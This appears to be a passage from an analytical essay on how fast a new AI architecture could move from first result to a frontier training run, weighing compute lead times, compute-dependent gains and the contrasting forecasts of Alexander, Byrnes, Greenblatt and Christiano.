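Money and construction matter more for an inventor outside the big labs. Epoch AI estimated the lead time for different amounts of compute, from planning to use:

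| Main step | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time needed, though Epoch AI says it could add as little as four months. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. A start-up could rent enough chips for a run of about 10^24 FLOP almost at once, but the next steps up would take years unless it joined a lab that already had the compute. If the new architecture needed a different kind of chip, everyone would face long lead times again, because designing and producing one takes two to three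 years, according to Hooker.

### Gains that appear only with a lot of compute

A lab has to know that a design is worth scaling before it starts, and small tests may not show this. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) call an improvement compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if it has little effect or even does harm in small runs but helps in large ones. Using published results, they classify the transformer (a 20- to 50-fold saving in compute) and mixture-of-experts (7- to 11-fold) as compute-dependent, and rotary encoding and layer normalisation (about 1.7-fold each) as compute-independent.

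They then trained small GPT-2-style models of two sizes for 50,000 steps each. A figure below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and a faster attention program together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

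The first two rows move in the direction the theory predicts, but only back to about 1. Two model sizes that differ by a factor of two can't show what happens at a thousand times the scale, and the supposedly compute-independent changes lost much of their benefit in the larger model. The results also have a problem. At the larger size, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified model, which should give a gain above 1 by the paper's own definition.

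The transformer is a weaker example of a hidden advantage than Sanderson and colleagues suggest. It already clearly outperformed the LSTM in the small models that Gundlach and colleagues trained, so a small lab could have seen that it had an advantage.

Josephson, a co-author of the Sanderson paper, concludes that researchers need a lot of compute to find and confirm the biggest advances. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve itself, objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few runs are at frontier scale. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is probably enough to show a compute-dependent gain. Epoch AI's figures imply that 100 H100s perform about 10^23 FLOP in two months. If Josephson is right, Alexander's case is stronger, because a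 leading lab could spot a good design long before paying for a frontier run, though a university group with eight chips would take longer.

### Byrnes's expectation of a sudden arrival

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that language models lack a fairly simple core of intelligence that the human brain has. The brain's cortex is a mostly uniform learning system, and its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet it let people invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how it works. Byrnes expects that someone will eventually find a similar algorithm, and that three things about it will then surprise people who are used to language models:

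- Compute. Training would need about a thousandth of what language models used in 2022. If GPT-3.5 is the yardstick, that is 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or about a day on 100 H100s.
- Research effort. Getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence (AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field) would take 0 to 30 person-years. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, implies millions.
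- Time. The same stretch would last between zero and two years, with training runs of perhaps a couple of weeks.

Byrnes expects so little remaining effort because the two kinds of AI learn differently. A language model gets most of its ability by imitating human text, so it becomes useful early but is then limited by what people have written. He argues that a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, and that by the time it could do anything language models can't, it would have overcome nearly every obstacle to superintelligence. He compares it to AlphaZero, which also taught itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took little more.

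A system that didn't need a frontier training run would never appear in a ranking by training compute, and its lag from first paper to first frontier run might never end. Anyone watching large data centres for warning would miss it.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that he expects people to build a weaker version first, probably combined with language models and trained on a huge cluster. He thinks that more than a year before a gaming graphics card could train a superintelligence, someone would use far more chips to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Greenblatt also doubts that a method with a simple core would take little work to develop, since a 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, yet getting from there to current systems took years. The AlphaZero comparison only partly supports Byrnes's view, because Go programs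 took many years to pass through the range of human skill. Greenblatt roughly estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more compute.

Byrnes answers that the claim covers only the period after the new approach does something impressive that language models can't do. The period before that could be long, and the system would look irrelevant the whole time. This makes the claim hard to test in advance, because Byrnes would expect to see a lack of progress until near the end.

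The two also disagree about how efficient the first useful version would be, but the wait for compute would be short in either case. Even if that version needed 1,000 times more training compute than Byrnes expects, it would need only as much as GPT-3.5 did, an amount many companies can now afford. Any delay would come from research, so past waits for hardware are weak evidence of how long it would last.

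### The case for small steps

Competitors in the nanoGPT speedrun try to train a small language model to a fixed level of quality as fast as possible. In a forum debate about new paradigms, one participant pointed out that 21 changes had cut the training time 15-fold. The changes covered nearly every part of the model and its code, and each sped up training by about 14% on average. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* mentions one that gave a 9% speedup and only required installing a newer version of PyTorch.

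Every speedrun entrant starts from a transformer, so the results show how a mature design improves but not how one gets replaced. Another participant in the debate made a similar point, that nobody invented the car by improving carriages or the refrigerator by improving cold cellars. The reply was that performance can still rise smoothly when the technology changes completely, as when early cars were only a little better than horses. Diffusion models fit this pattern, since they made worse images than their rivals for five years and at first overtook them only narrowly.

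In 2021, Christiano had a related debate about Kaplan and colleagues' chart comparing LSTMs with transformers. Christiano's opponent took the chart to show that LSTMs stopped improving at around 100 million parameters. The opponent argued that without the transformer there would have been no GPT-3, and unused compute would have accumulated until someone found a design that could use it. Christiano replied that the gap between the curves was too small to imply this, and that researchers were already combining attention with LSTMs before 2017.

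Some of the historical evidence counts against the opponent's view. Google's translation LSTMs of 2014 already had 384 million parameters each, and modified recurrent models later grew much larger, with RWKV reaching 14 billion by 2023. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's lead grows with scale, which supports the opponent's claim that the two designs differ in kind. The chart can't settle what would have happened without the transformer, since that depends on how well the same researchers would have done with another architecture.

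Christiano agreed that a sudden jump could happen if labs had far more compute than their current methods could use, but didn't expect that, because most of the feasible growth in compute would already have happened by then. Alexander starts from nearly the same fact and concludes that the lag would be short. Both can be right, because a design that arrives after the scale-up gets a frontier run sooner but can't then benefit from a further 10,000-fold increase in compute, as the transformer did. To cause a sudden jump, it would have to perform much better with the compute that labs already have.

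### Shared parts and tools

One of the two main factual disagreements between these forecasts is whether past designs were waiting for compute. Convolutional networks mostly were, while diffusion models and mixture-of-experts mostly weren't. Alexander's argument applies only to the part of a lag spent waiting for compute.

The speed would also depend on how much the next architecture has in common with the transformer. Labs moved quickly when designs shared most of their parts, as Google did with vision transformers and Amazon did when it converted transformers to hybrids. A design that shares nothing with the transformer would need new kernels, new tuning rules and a full training run from random parameters.

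AI may reduce the software part of that work, since an early version of K3 wrote much of the low-level code for its own architecture. Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on this, because a small enough network would run acceptably on ordinary software. Alexander's timetable does, if the new paradigm differs from the transformer as much as the transformer did from the LSTM.

### Would a lab take the gamble?

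A lab with spare compute may still choose not to spend it on an unproven architecture. Alexander expects frontier labs to leave new paradigms alone as long as language models keep improving with scale, which they still are. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Meta was similarly cautious when it kept Llama 3 dense.

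If progress did stall, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while labs test existing proposals, and then scaling would resume. The search would probably take little compute. About one in nine of the transformer modifications on two old lists later reached GPT-3's scale. If entirely new designs succeeded as often, which is optimistic, a lab might have to test nine to find one that works. Nine runs of 10^25 FLOP would use 9% of the compute in one frontier run of 10^27. But a design whose advantage appears only above 10^25 FLOP would fail the test, which is the problem Sanderson and colleagues describe.

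Smaller labs have less to lose by trying an unproven architecture, and many have chips. According to Epoch AI, organizations other than the top frontier labs use a large part of the world's AI compute, although the top labs' share may grow a lot within a few years. The boldest published changes so far, such as K3's mostly recurrent layers, have come from labs behind the frontier. A new architecture might therefore appear first in a smaller lab's mid-sized model, and the wait for a frontier run would then include the time the leading labs took to believe the result.

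### Evidence that would favour each view

The strongest evidence for Alexander's view would be a design without softmax attention that went from a good result at around 10^23 FLOP to a frontier run within about a year. If a design had already matched transformers in medium-sized tests, and labs with plenty of compute still took several years to scale it up, that would be evidence against the view. Text diffusion hasn't yet matched transformers in this way, because it still takes more compute to train.

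Good evidence for Byrnes's view would be a system that did something language models couldn't, after training with less than about 10^22 FLOP and without imitating human text. His case would be strong if a few people then improved it enormously within months. Greenblatt would look right if the first such system needed a giant cluster, or took thousands of person-years to become generally useful.

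If architectures improve in small steps, new designs should enter frontier models as parts of hybrids and reduce compute only modestly at first. The 1.16-fold gain that Moonshot measured for Kimi Linear fits this view. A first large run that beat the best transformer with a tenth of the compute would be hard to reconcile with it. Outsiders may not see any of this when it happens, since a closed lab could switch architectures without disclosing it.
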